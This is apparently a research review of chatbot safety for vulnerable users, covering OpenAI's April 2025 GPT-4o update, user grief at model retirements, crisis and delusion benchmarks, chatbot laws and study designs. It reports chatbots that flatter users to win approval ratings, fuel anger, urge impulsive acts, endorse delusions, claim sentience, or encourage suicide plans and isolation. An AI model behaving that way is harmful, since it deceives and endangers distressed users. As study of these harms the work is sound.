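Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people tell a chatbot they are thinking about suicide, and an update raises how many of them see a helpline number from 500 to 900. If one in ten people who see the number call it, 40 more people speak to a counsellor. But if 60 others feel dismissed and stop confiding in anyone, the update may do more harm than good. A test that checked only the chatbot's replies would show the rise from 500 to 900, but not the extra calls or the people who stopped confiding.

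Wording that shows uncertainty is meant to stop users from believing wrong answers. An instruction to hedge greatly improved one model's calibration but barely changed another's. People who read hedged reasoning noticed more of its errors than people who read confident reasoning. No published trial appears to have tested whether hedging improves anyone's health. Hedging could also do harm when the advice is good. A man with chest pain may wait until morning if a chatbot tells him he might want to consider calling an ambulance.

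### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training against sycophancy is meant to prevent flattering replies. The best-documented failure is an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from May 2024.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was flattering users and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

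OpenAI first explained, in a statement that a user reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

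OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. People tend to like being agreed with, so a trial release that measures only approval is a poor way to catch sycophancy and could make a more sycophantic model look like an improvement.

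OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let some users try updates early and give direct feedback, and to block a release over problems with the model's personality even if other results looked good. These changes address the chatbot's behaviour, but the company did not estimate how many people the update had harmed, so nobody can say how many people it protected by withdrawing the update.

Experiments suggest that a safeguard's benefit per conversation may be small for most people. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that in political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, a short chat with a validating chatbot made people's views about 2.7 percentage points more extreme and 4 points more certain. The benefit could be much larger for someone who is becoming delusional.

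### How users reacted to losing GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model from most users' accounts. Within days it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, many of whom had protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to a different model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

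OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered more control over warmth and tone. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers had regained access to GPT-4o, so the 0.1% figure probably understates how many people would have chosen it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the company retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, so users who had switched to that model had to switch again.

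Some users described losing GPT-4o as a bereavement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest over its removal in August 2025. About 27% expressed personal attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user reported crying all morning.

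Others were angry at having no say. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equal replacement. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement, although OpenAI had given two weeks' notice.

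These posts show that some people were distressed, but not how many or for how long. Everyone in both studies had used a protest hashtag, and Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts. People protesting also write for an audience, and may exaggerate or play down their grief.

### Distress after other companions changed

Replika provides better evidence that removing a companion can itself cause distress, because researchers could compare users' posts before and after a sudden change. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could see sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for everyone. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reports that a companion that had flirted with its user the day before replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let existing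 users restore the old version.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the change. According to the review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, negative posts of all kinds stayed more common for almost a month. The review also describes a survey in which users who felt their Replika's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health.

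Loneliness or a break-up can't easily explain the timing, since thousands of users' lives did not change on the same day. But the 0.65% is a share of posts, not people, and it may have been affected by distressed users posting for the first time and contented ones keeping quiet. Smaller changes had upset users too. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) describes "post-update blues", which lasted from a few hours to a couple of months when an update altered a Replika's manner or memory.

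*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of companions that changed or disappeared. Users described the experience much as people describe a break-up, or grief for someone whose importance others don't recognise. The reviewers call this conclusion preliminary and don't treat emotional dependence on a companion as an established clinical disorder.

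People who lose access to a chatbot don't necessarily turn to a person for support. Slingshot AI withdrew Ash, its wellbeing chatbot, from the UK in January 2026 because of uncertainty about regulation. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) asked 393 former users where they had mainly gone for support. About 27% named general chatbots, 8% a private therapist and 5% the National Health Service, while 26% had sought no support. Of the 272 people who left usable comments, 16% expressed distress at the loss.

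These results probably overstate how bad the withdrawal was for the average user. Only 5.3% of the people invited took part, and they had used Ash far more than those who did not reply (a median of ten sessions, compared with two). Most of the researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which had an interest in showing that people missed its product.

Distress after a removal doesn't prove that the company should have kept the chatbot. Some users may be upset for a month and then see more of their friends, and a person whose delusions a chatbot was feeding may recover sooner without it. No published study appears to have measured both the benefits and the harms of losing GPT-4o. Companies still have good reason to give notice before a removal. *After the lights go out*, a study of the shutdown of a Chinese AI agent, points out that users can save their conversations and plan a move while the service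 is still running. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that a sudden loss could be more dangerous for someone with a delusional attachment.

### How researchers score crisis conversations

Detecting distress and referring people to human help are meant to stop a crisis from getting worse. Researchers test this safeguard by having a chatbot talk to a simulated user over several turns, then having people or other AI models score its replies.

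*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) presents psychosis-bench, an influential test with 16 cases of 12 turns each. The test gives separate scores for confirming a delusion, enabling harm and directing the user to help. Separate scores matter because a chatbot can recommend a therapist and endorse the delusion in the same reply.

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, used a different list of requirements for each of 718 conversations about suicide or self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's messages, revised the requirements and gave each one a weight from 1 to 20. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether the chatbot's final reply met each requirement:

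score = total weight of the requirements met ÷ total weight of all requirements

Suppose a reply earns 20 points for asking whether the user is safe, 15 for giving a crisis line and 5 for acknowledging the user's pain. A reply that omits only the crisis line scores 25 out of 40, or 62.5%.

Among 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest at 88.4%, and the median was 71.4%. Most models rarely wrote anything harmful or preachy. They did worse at calming the situation, where the median model met 46% of the weighted requirements. Even when a model met every requirement for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step towards getting help 35% of the time. Usually the referral was incomplete, but in 18% of those cases the final reply offered no route to human help.

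The AI judges agreed with clinicians about individual requirements slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other. But Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that the total score matches clinicians' overall opinion of a reply. Reply length also affects the ranking, and a frightened person may not read a long reply to the end.

### Results for companion apps and general chatbots

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested public products instead of the models behind them. The team, mostly from a Singapore government agency, created six simulated users, including a teenage boy and an elderly widow. Each user had two versions, one thinking about suicide and the other planning it. A language model played these users in 960 conversations of 20 turns, and GPT-5.4 flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging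 a plan or discouraging contact with other people.

| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps made crisis referrals far less often than the general chatbots (5.4% against 82.9%). They also received more flags for harmful responses when the user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. Replika's flags rose from 6 to 18 per conversation. Even the safest products, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each received at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations. Grok fully recognised the danger in 85% of conversations but still often responded harmfully.

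The gap between the best and worst products is so large that scoring errors are unlikely to explain it all. The exact percentages are less certain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but this review did not include testing how accurately GPT-5.4 applied them. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as one of the safest-scoring products. The results date from mid-2026, and the companies may have changed the products since.

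### Results for users with delusions

A safeguard that works for distressed users can fail when the user also has a delusion. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of simulated conversations in which the user was equally distressed but had a delusion in only one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61%. Once the user began talking about self-harm or violence, the small OLMo 3 model pointed to help in 37% of replies to users without a delusion, but in only 8% of replies to users with one.

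The models detected the distress. When Aquilina and colleagues told them to assess it before replying, they rated it as at least moderate in most cases, with or without a delusion. Among the four open models, this step cut the odds of a more harmful reply by 64% in ordinary distress, an odds ratio of 0.36. With a delusion, that ratio was 2.69 times as high, or about 0.97, so the step cut the odds by only about 3%.

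Telling the models to look for delusions and plan a suitable response worked better. However, OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, and the smallest Llama model wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users without delusions. So many false alarms could make ordinary users feel that the chatbot is treating them as delusional.

How quickly a safeguard takes effect also matters. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026), 15 models received the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional man who was slowly becoming psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated the replies. GPT-4o first described his experiences as a possible mental health problem on day 22, compared with day 7 and day 14 for two versions of GPT-5.1. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never described them that way.

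GPT-5.1 never suggested that the man step away from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, which Sterna and colleagues consider premature, and kept repeating it. They ran only one conversation per model, and the man's messages stayed the same whatever the chatbot wrote. A real user might have followed the advice, argued with it or opened a different app.

### Why a better score may not mean fewer harmed users

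Suppose a company halves its chatbot's failures on one of these tests. The number of people harmed would also halve if real crises resembled the test and users responded as the researchers hoped. It might hardly change if most harm came from conversations lasting weeks, which a 20-turn test doesn't cover. It could rise if publicity about the better score persuaded more people in crisis to rely on the chatbot instead of a person.

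Aquilina and colleagues also note that their scores describe replies, not clinical outcomes. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) checked AI judges against human ratings of replies to users with psychosis. This kind of check can make the scoring more accurate, but it can't show what happens to the users.

No published study appears to have followed chatbot users to find out whether they contact the services they are referred to, or whether those services help them. Even a correct referral may not lead to treatment for months in the UK, where an estimated 1.8 million people are on waiting lists for mental health care, according to Stamatis and colleagues. These tests are most useful for finding dangerous products. Replika's results are a good reason not to recommend it to a suicidal teenager, even though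 nobody knows how many people such replies have harmed.

### Break reminders, age checks and claims of feeling

Break reminders are meant to interrupt long sessions before they displace sleep or time with people. ChatGPT shows them during extended use, and California requires them every three hours for children who use companion chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a commission that advises Virginia's legislature, recommends reminders every two hours for all users. No published trial appears to have tested whether these reminders make people stop, sleep more or feel better.

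A reminder that appears after three hours of chatting would reach few people. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two and a half hours every night would never see the reminder, even though those hours could replace most of an evening with friends.

Age checks are meant to keep children away from riskier features. By January 2026, OpenAI had introduced software in most countries that predicts whether a user is under 18. Its announcement gave no error rates, and even a fairly accurate system could restrict many adults. If 10 of every 100 users are children and the software correctly classifies 90% of each age group, it will identify nine children and wrongly treat nine adults as children. JCOTS says age checks may also require companies to collect more data about children.

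A company can also make the chatbot itself safer for children. OpenAI told Levy that the teenage version of ChatGPT reduces exposure to material on self-harm, violence and eating disorders. Parental controls work only if a parent uses them. Young people whose caregivers had not helped when asked were more likely to use AI for their mental health, so the children who most need the controls may benefit least from them. There seem to be no published results on whether age checks or parental controls improve children's mental health.

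Limits on claims of feeling or consciousness are meant to weaken false beliefs about the chatbot and unhealthy attachment to it. The evidence that they work is indirect. In the chat logs of people who reported harm, conversations lasted longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. In the UK trial of warmer and colder chatbots, the relationship-seeking versions left users sadder when conversations ended but no worse in overall emotional health. Those versions were warmer in other ways too, so the trial can't show what would happen if a company removed only the claims of feeling.

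A notice that the chatbot isn't human is a weaker measure, because many attached users already know that. The woman who believed that ChatGPT could reach her dead brother had worked with language models. Colder replies could also deprive lonely users of some of the short-term relief they get from feeling heard.

### What chatbot laws require

In 2025, New York passed the first American law specifically on companion chatbots. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing chatbots from producing material that encourages suicide or self-harm. Operators must also tell children that the chatbot is not human, remind them to take breaks, and prevent sexually explicit content.

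By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS. Most bills have similar provisions:

- regular notices that the chatbot isn't human
- procedures for detecting a crisis and referring the user to help
- a ban on posing as a licensed medical professional
- reports to the state on safety and harmful incidents
- stricter limits for children on sexual content and manipulative design

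JCOTS warns that long lists of exemptions could leave some mainstream chatbots uncovered, and that terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after the industry won changes to it. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, although the House had approved a bill that would require break reminders and crisis resources for children.

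The main rules elsewhere are broader. The European Union's AI Act bans some harmful manipulation and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Australia's online safety codes require companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual and self-harm material. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules that included a reminder after two hours of continuous use and human intervention when a user threatens suicide. According to Stamatis and colleagues, wellbeing chatbots in the UK may be subject to medical device rules, but general chatbots that people use for the same purpose are not.

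No published evaluation appears to have measured whether any of these laws has reduced harm. A bill in Congress, the SAFE BOTs Act, would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect children's mental health, but it would also stop states from passing their own laws on the same matters. JCOTS recommends that if Virginia passes a law, the state review it after one year, using companies' risk assessments and reports of harmful incidents.

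Company reports alone would be hard to interpret. If a chatbot makes 10,000 crisis referrals one year and 20,000 the next, it may have become better at noticing distress, gained more users or made more of them distressed. Regulators would at least need to know how many people used the chatbot, how often it missed a crisis, and what happened to a sample of the people it referred.

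## Designing studies that could measure long-run social effects

No published study appears to have followed people from before they began using chatbots heavily until years later. Researchers would need several designs to do this well, because a study large enough to detect a change in loneliness could be far too small to detect a change in psychosis. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which combines Reddit data with users' own accounts, also argues that no single method can capture the effects of companion chatbots.

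### Deciding exactly what to ask

The question of whether chatbots damage people's social lives is too vague to test until researchers specify the kind of use, the comparison, the population, the follow-up period and the outcome. For example, they might ask whether 12-year-olds who have a companion chatbot for three years spend less time with friends at 15 than similar children who have only a general assistant.

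Any of these choices could change the answer. A companion chatbot might replace some of a sociable 12-year-old's evenings with friends but give an 80-year-old widower his only conversation of the day.

Study length matters because some effects take longer to appear than others. Guingrich and Graziano cite evidence that people form a relationship with a chatbot after about a week of regular use, so a three-week trial could capture the start of such a relationship. Friendships can take years to lapse, and a girl who avoids arguments at 13 may not notice her lack of practice until she shares a flat at 20.

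Researchers also need to name in advance some outcomes a chatbot might improve. If they ask only about loneliness and dependence, they can't discover whether users got better at difficult conversations.

### Effects on friends, families and communities

Trials that randomly assign individuals can miss effects on other people. Suppose researchers give a companion chatbot to 50 of the 100 pupils in a year group, and every user has a best friend among the other 50. The users reply to their friends less often, and all 100 pupils become lonelier by the same amount. The researchers find no difference between the groups, even though the chatbot harmed both.

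Researchers can detect this kind of spillover by assigning whole schools to different conditions. They could offer a programme for cutting down on companion chatbots to no pupils in some schools, a random half in others, and everyone in the rest. If pupils who were not offered the programme are less lonely in schools where half the pupils were offered it than in schools where none were, the benefit has probably spread. Researchers could also assign friendship groups, after asking pupils to name their friends, but these groups overlap, so some of the effect would spread between them.

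To measure effects on families, researchers would have to question partners, parents or children directly, because a man who takes his worries to a chatbot every night may not know whether his wife feels shut out or relieved.

Effects on communities are even harder to measure. If a youth club closes because too few members turn up, persuading three of them to use chatbots less would not reopen it. Researchers could compare club attendance in towns with more and less chatbot use, but towns differ in many other ways.

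### Sample sizes for common outcomes

To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a trial needs about 1,570 people in each group, using the same formula as for the shorter trials:

people per group ≈ 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² = 1,568

If 1,568 people per group must answer the final survey and only 37% remain, as in the Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers must recruit about 4,200 people per group (1,568 ÷ 0.37). A larger sample doesn't correct the bias when people who leave differ from those who stay, so it would be better to spend some of the recruitment money on keeping in touch with participants.

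Assigning whole schools takes more people, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. The number needed grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of pupils per school, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) is the share of variation in loneliness that lies between schools. With 100 pupils per school and an assumed ICC of 0.02, the factor is 2.98, so each group would need about 4,700 pupils, or 47 schools, at the final survey.

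Observational studies also need larger samples when few participants use chatbots in the way being studied. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, 2.7% of whom had used chatbots for mental health support. At that rate, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between users and non-users would take about 30,000 students, only about 800 of them users. If 12% were users, as in Pew's survey of American teenagers, about 7,400 students would be enough.

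Nearly all the English users were also getting help from friends, family or professionals. A similar study would therefore include very few teenagers who relied on a chatbot alone, and researchers would probably have to recruit them separately.

### Sample sizes for psychosis and suicide

Researchers planning a study of first psychotic episodes need to know how often these episodes occur. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of adults and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years (95% interval 22.0 to 31.7). A person-year is one person followed for one year.

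The number of cases a study needs is roughly:

cases ≈ (2.8 ÷ ln R)² ÷ [p × (1 − p)]

R is the rate among heavy users divided by the rate among everyone else, ln is the natural logarithm, and p is the share of participants who are heavy users. If heavy use doubles the rate and half the participants are heavy users, the study needs about 65 cases. The average rate across both groups would be about 40 per 100,000 a year, so 65 cases would take roughly 160,000 person-years. The table shows how quickly that number grows under less favourable assumptions. The last row uses the worldwide suicide rate of about nine per 100,000 a year.

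| Effect of heavy use | Heavy users' share of participants | Cases needed | Person-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles first psychosis | 50% | 65 | 160,000 |
| Doubles first psychosis | 5% | 340 | 1.2 million |
| Raises first psychosis by 20% | 50% | 940 | 3.2 million |
| Doubles suicide | 50% | 65 | 480,000 |

Even under the best assumptions, a study as large as the French trial of personal AI conversations (12,365 people) would have to run for 13 years without losing any participants. Recruiting young adults would help, because psychosis is more common among them.

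Studies of suicide and first episodes of psychosis need registries, which are health or death records covering a whole population. Studies of first episodes of mania probably do too. Surveys suit loneliness, emotional dependence and time with friends, which are common and which hospitals don't routinely record. Studies of depression need both, because registries record depression only in people who seek treatment.

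Researchers must also identify cases the same way among users and non-users. Jongsma and colleagues found that rates of non-affective psychosis, which includes schizophrenia, were nearly ten times as high in studies using population registers as in studies that counted people who came to a particular service. A researcher who took chatbot users from a register and non-users from a clinic could therefore find a large difference even if chatbots had no effect.

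### Cohorts that begin before heavy use

A cohort study follows the same people over time without assigning them to experimental groups. If it begins before they use chatbots heavily, researchers can record their friendships, moods and home lives first. They can then see whether a child withdrew from friends before or after starting to use a companion chatbot.

Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill who also works for the American Psychological Association, considers such studies the highest priority. In his written answers to senators, *"Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots" Questions for the Record* (Prinstein, 2025), he recommends following diverse groups of children for many years and measuring their social skills, relationships and mental health in adulthood.

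The study would have to enroll children before age 14, or it would miss the start of many children's chatbot use. Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state, and more than half already used chatbots, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). About two to four children in each classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

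Even a cohort study that enrolled children at age eight couldn't rule out confounding by later events, such as bullying, though frequent surveys would record some of them.

Participants' past use of AI companions can also complicate these studies. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), the early responses of people who already had a companion to a new chatbot largely mirrored their experiences with the existing one. Researchers who want to observe a bond forming should therefore recruit people who have not used a companion before.

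### Trials that encourage or limit use

Researchers could help heavy users of companion chatbots cut down, since they couldn't ethically assign teenagers to use one for four hours a night. Half the volunteers might get a monthly call from a coach and an app that limits their use. The other half would need calls about something unrelated, such as household budgeting, because talking to a friendly coach could itself ease loneliness.

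Not everyone would cut down, and some people in the comparison group would do so on their own. Researchers can allow for this by dividing the difference in outcome by the difference in the share who cut down:

effect of cutting down = difference in loneliness ÷ difference in share who cut down

Suppose that 50% of the coached group and 10% of the comparison group cut down, and that the coached group ends up less lonely by 0.04 standard deviations. The estimated effect of cutting down is 0.04 ÷ 0.4, or 0.1 standard deviations. A trial would need about 9,800 people per group to detect the 0.04 difference, which is smaller than the effect of cutting down because the coaching didn't change everyone's habits.

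The estimate applies only to people who cut down because of the help. The most dependent users may be the least able to cut down, and the trial would reveal little about them. The trial could still show whether a year of lighter use makes other heavy users less lonely, which the existing trials were too short to test.

### Randomised product features

Technology companies often test a feature by giving it to a random share of users. They could do the same with memory, voice, break reminders or a chatbot's claims to have feelings, then survey users a year later. With 100,000 respondents in each group, researchers could detect a difference of just over 0.01 standard deviations, far smaller than most users would notice.

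Randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot is probably the best way to find out which of its features matter. If people whose companion never claims to have feelings are less dependent on it a year later than people whose companion does, the claims are the likely cause. But everyone in the study would be using a chatbot, so the study couldn't show whether they would be better off without one.

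Academics can run smaller versions of these trials without a company's involvement. *How AI Companionship Develops* reports that general-purpose chatbots can evoke experiences similar to the ones people have with their own companions. It recommends including a plain chatbot in such experiments so that researchers don't assume human-like features help.

### Laws and withdrawals as natural experiments

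Sometimes a government or company changes people's chatbot use in a way that resembles a trial. American states are passing chatbot laws at different times, so researchers can compare changes in states with a law to changes in states that don't have one yet.

In an invented example, hospital visits for self-harm fall from 400 to 380 per 100,000 teenagers in the states with a law and rise from 400 to 410 elsewhere. The estimated effect is −20 − 10, or 30 fewer visits per 100,000. This estimate is right only if visits would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states without the law, which researchers can partly check by comparing the two groups' trends in earlier years.

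A state law's effect on self-harm may be too small to detect in statewide data. If 5% of teenagers are heavy users of companion chatbots and a law cuts their self-harm by a fifth, the overall rate among teenagers falls by about 1%. Companies may also adopt one state's rules nationwide, which would leave no states without the rules for comparison. A legislature could make a new rule easier to evaluate by introducing it in randomly chosen counties first, if companies could apply it county by county.

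Withdrawing a chatbot shows how losing it affects people, which may differ from the effect of never having used it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on a single date, which left few similar users who still had it to serve as a comparison group. If a company instead removed a model from randomly chosen groups at different times over three months, researchers could compare people who had lost it with people who still had it. They could see how long the distress lasted and whether people saw more of their friends afterwards.

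### Linking chat logs to health records

Registries rarely record chatbot use, as the Danish study showed. To study psychosis, researchers would need people's consent to link their chat logs to their health records. Prinstein calls such links the basis for "the most powerful research". Bergson and colleagues, who studied hospital notes in Tennessee, also call for studies that collect chat logs as events unfold.

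A case-control study could make it affordable to test whether heavy chatbot use is linked to psychosis. It would need far fewer people than a cohort study because it starts with people who have already become ill. Researchers would ask patients with a first psychotic episode, and similar people who stayed well, for their earlier chat logs. If 10% of the well group had used chatbots heavily, a study of about 280 people in each group could detect a doubling of the odds of psychosis among heavy users.

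The logs would show how much each person used the chatbot before the first recorded symptoms, and whether it agreed with delusional ideas. But the early signs of psychosis can go unrecorded for months and may increase chatbot use. People who are suspicious of researchers may also refuse to share their messages. Researchers could reduce refusals by asking cohort members for consent at the start, while they are well, and letting them withdraw it later.

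### What to measure

A long study should measure every step between a chatbot's answer and a harm. Otherwise, researchers might find that heavy users became lonelier but not know whether the cause was false answers, flattery or the time spent using the chatbot.

| Measure | How to collect it | Problem to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and timing of use | Device or company logs covering every chatbot the person uses | One company's log misses use of other chatbots; total hours hide use late at night |
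| Message content | Transcripts, with people checking a sample of any automated sorting | Memory and custom instructions may not appear in them |
| Confidence and accuracy | Experts rate the wording and check the facts in a random sample of answers | People who ask harder questions will get more wrong answers |
| In-person contact | Short phone surveys at random times, plus friends' own reports | Answering surveys may prompt people to make plans |
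| Belief certainty | Ratings from 0 to 100 for the same beliefs before and during use | A strong belief is not necessarily a delusion |
| Clinical outcomes | Questionnaires, health records, and interviews by clinicians who don't know how much the person uses chatbots | Records miss people who never seek help |

If researchers collected both chatbots' answers and users' beliefs, they could test the effects of false confidence in ordinary life. They could check whether someone became more certain of a claim after a chatbot stated it firmly, whether this happened as often when the claim was wrong, and whether the person then acted on the claim.

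Researchers may not need full transcripts from most participants. They could log how much everyone uses the chatbot and read messages only from a random sample, people who become ill, and similar people who don't. This would save money and expose fewer private conversations.

### When the chatbot changes during a study

Someone who began using ChatGPT in early 2025 would have used GPT-4o, GPT-5 and several later models by the end of 2026. If that person's loneliness changed, the cause could be the length of use or a change of model.

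Researchers can record which model produced each message and run the same set of test conversations on every new version. If sycophancy drops sharply after an update, they can check whether users' certainty changes too. Some participants also need to start later than others, so that the second year of use doesn't coincide with the same model for everyone.

Researchers could keep one openly available model unchanged throughout a trial. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, recommend giving priority to open models in psychological research. But a model that was impressive in the first year may seem poor by the third, and participants could drift to newer products, so an unchanged model suits a trial lasting months better than one lasting years.

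### Who controls the data

Companies hold the best records of how people use chatbots. The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, argues that researchers can usually get this data only through temporary partnerships that depend on personal contacts. Researchers then have to trust that the data is complete, and may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company. The group has an interest in the debate because it advised the legal team of the Raine family, who are suing OpenAI, but these problems exist regardless of that interest.

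Researchers can bypass the companies by asking users to donate their chats, but volunteers differ from other users, as Moore and colleagues' study of 19 people's logs showed. The Center for Humane Technology also notes that much of WildChat, a large public collection of donated chats, comes from obsolete models. It recommends seeking both company data and donated chats.

The group suggests several models from medicine. UK Biobank follows half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers anywhere study their data. In the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System, hospitals and insurers keep their own records, and researchers send questions and receive only the answers. A similar system for chatbots could keep transcripts private while counting how many heavy users later went to hospital. It would work only if companies were required or chose to take part, and if outsiders could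 check the results.

Prinstein wants the law to guarantee independent researchers access to data. He supports the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on social media data. Senator Chris Coons, who co-leads the bill, told him in September 2025 that he was developing similar legislation for AI companies. Prinstein says the data researchers need include chats, the models' training data, and the algorithms that control the models' responses.

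### Privacy and research ethics

A chat log can identify someone even after names are removed. A few messages about a rare illness, a small town and a divorce could be enough, and they may also reveal secrets about a spouse who never agreed to take part. Researchers should keep transcripts on secure systems and avoid publishing very small counts, as the Danish team did.

Consent is especially hard with teenagers. Prinstein argues that most adolescents can't give informed consent to the "vast and opaque" data collection of current products. Ethics committees usually require a parent's permission for research on children. But Prinstein told NPR, according to SmarterArticles, that pupils were using chatbots for reasons they wouldn't share with parents or teachers. Those pupils might refuse to join a study their parents knew about, or use a different account while it lasted. A promise not to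 show parents the transcripts, except in an emergency, would probably help.

Researchers also have to decide what to do when a participant writes about suicide. If they read the logs once a year, they may find a plan months too late. If they monitor messages as people write them and offer help, they may improve the outcome they are trying to measure. They should still offer help and record it. Participants need to know from the start whether anyone will see their messages in time to respond.

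Researchers can't ethically give a flattering chatbot to people at risk of psychosis, but they could test whether advice to limit chatbot use, added to patients' normal care, prevents relapses. Some doctors already give this advice.

### What the published research agendas ask for

Several groups have set out what researchers should study next, and their proposals cover different parts of the problem.

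Besides long-term cohort studies, Prinstein asks for research on AI toys and infants' attachment to their carers, audits of bias, and checks on the accuracy of chatbots' diagnoses. He also proposes experiments comparing how adolescents handle a disagreement with a person and an interaction with an agreeable chatbot. The audits and accuracy checks would test what chatbots write, so they couldn't measure long-run social effects by themselves.

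Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes a narrower agenda from the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. It has three parts: case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity as they use a chatbot. He says he is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but adds that his opinion is uninteresting until researchers test it. These studies could help explain how delusions develop, but not how often chatbots cause them. His later study of Danish records is a step towards estimating how often this happens.

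The broadest agenda comes from an online workshop that Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) held on 29 January 2026 with support from the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) reports that more than 30 experts recommended monitoring the mental health effects of all generative AI, including products not designed for mental health. TU Delft's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* (2026) lists social connectedness, depressive symptoms and, in the long term, emotional dependence as examples of what to monitor. Participants also called for independent funding and agreement on how to measure harm and benefit. Without that agreement, studies of dependence could use different questions, making their results impossible to combine.

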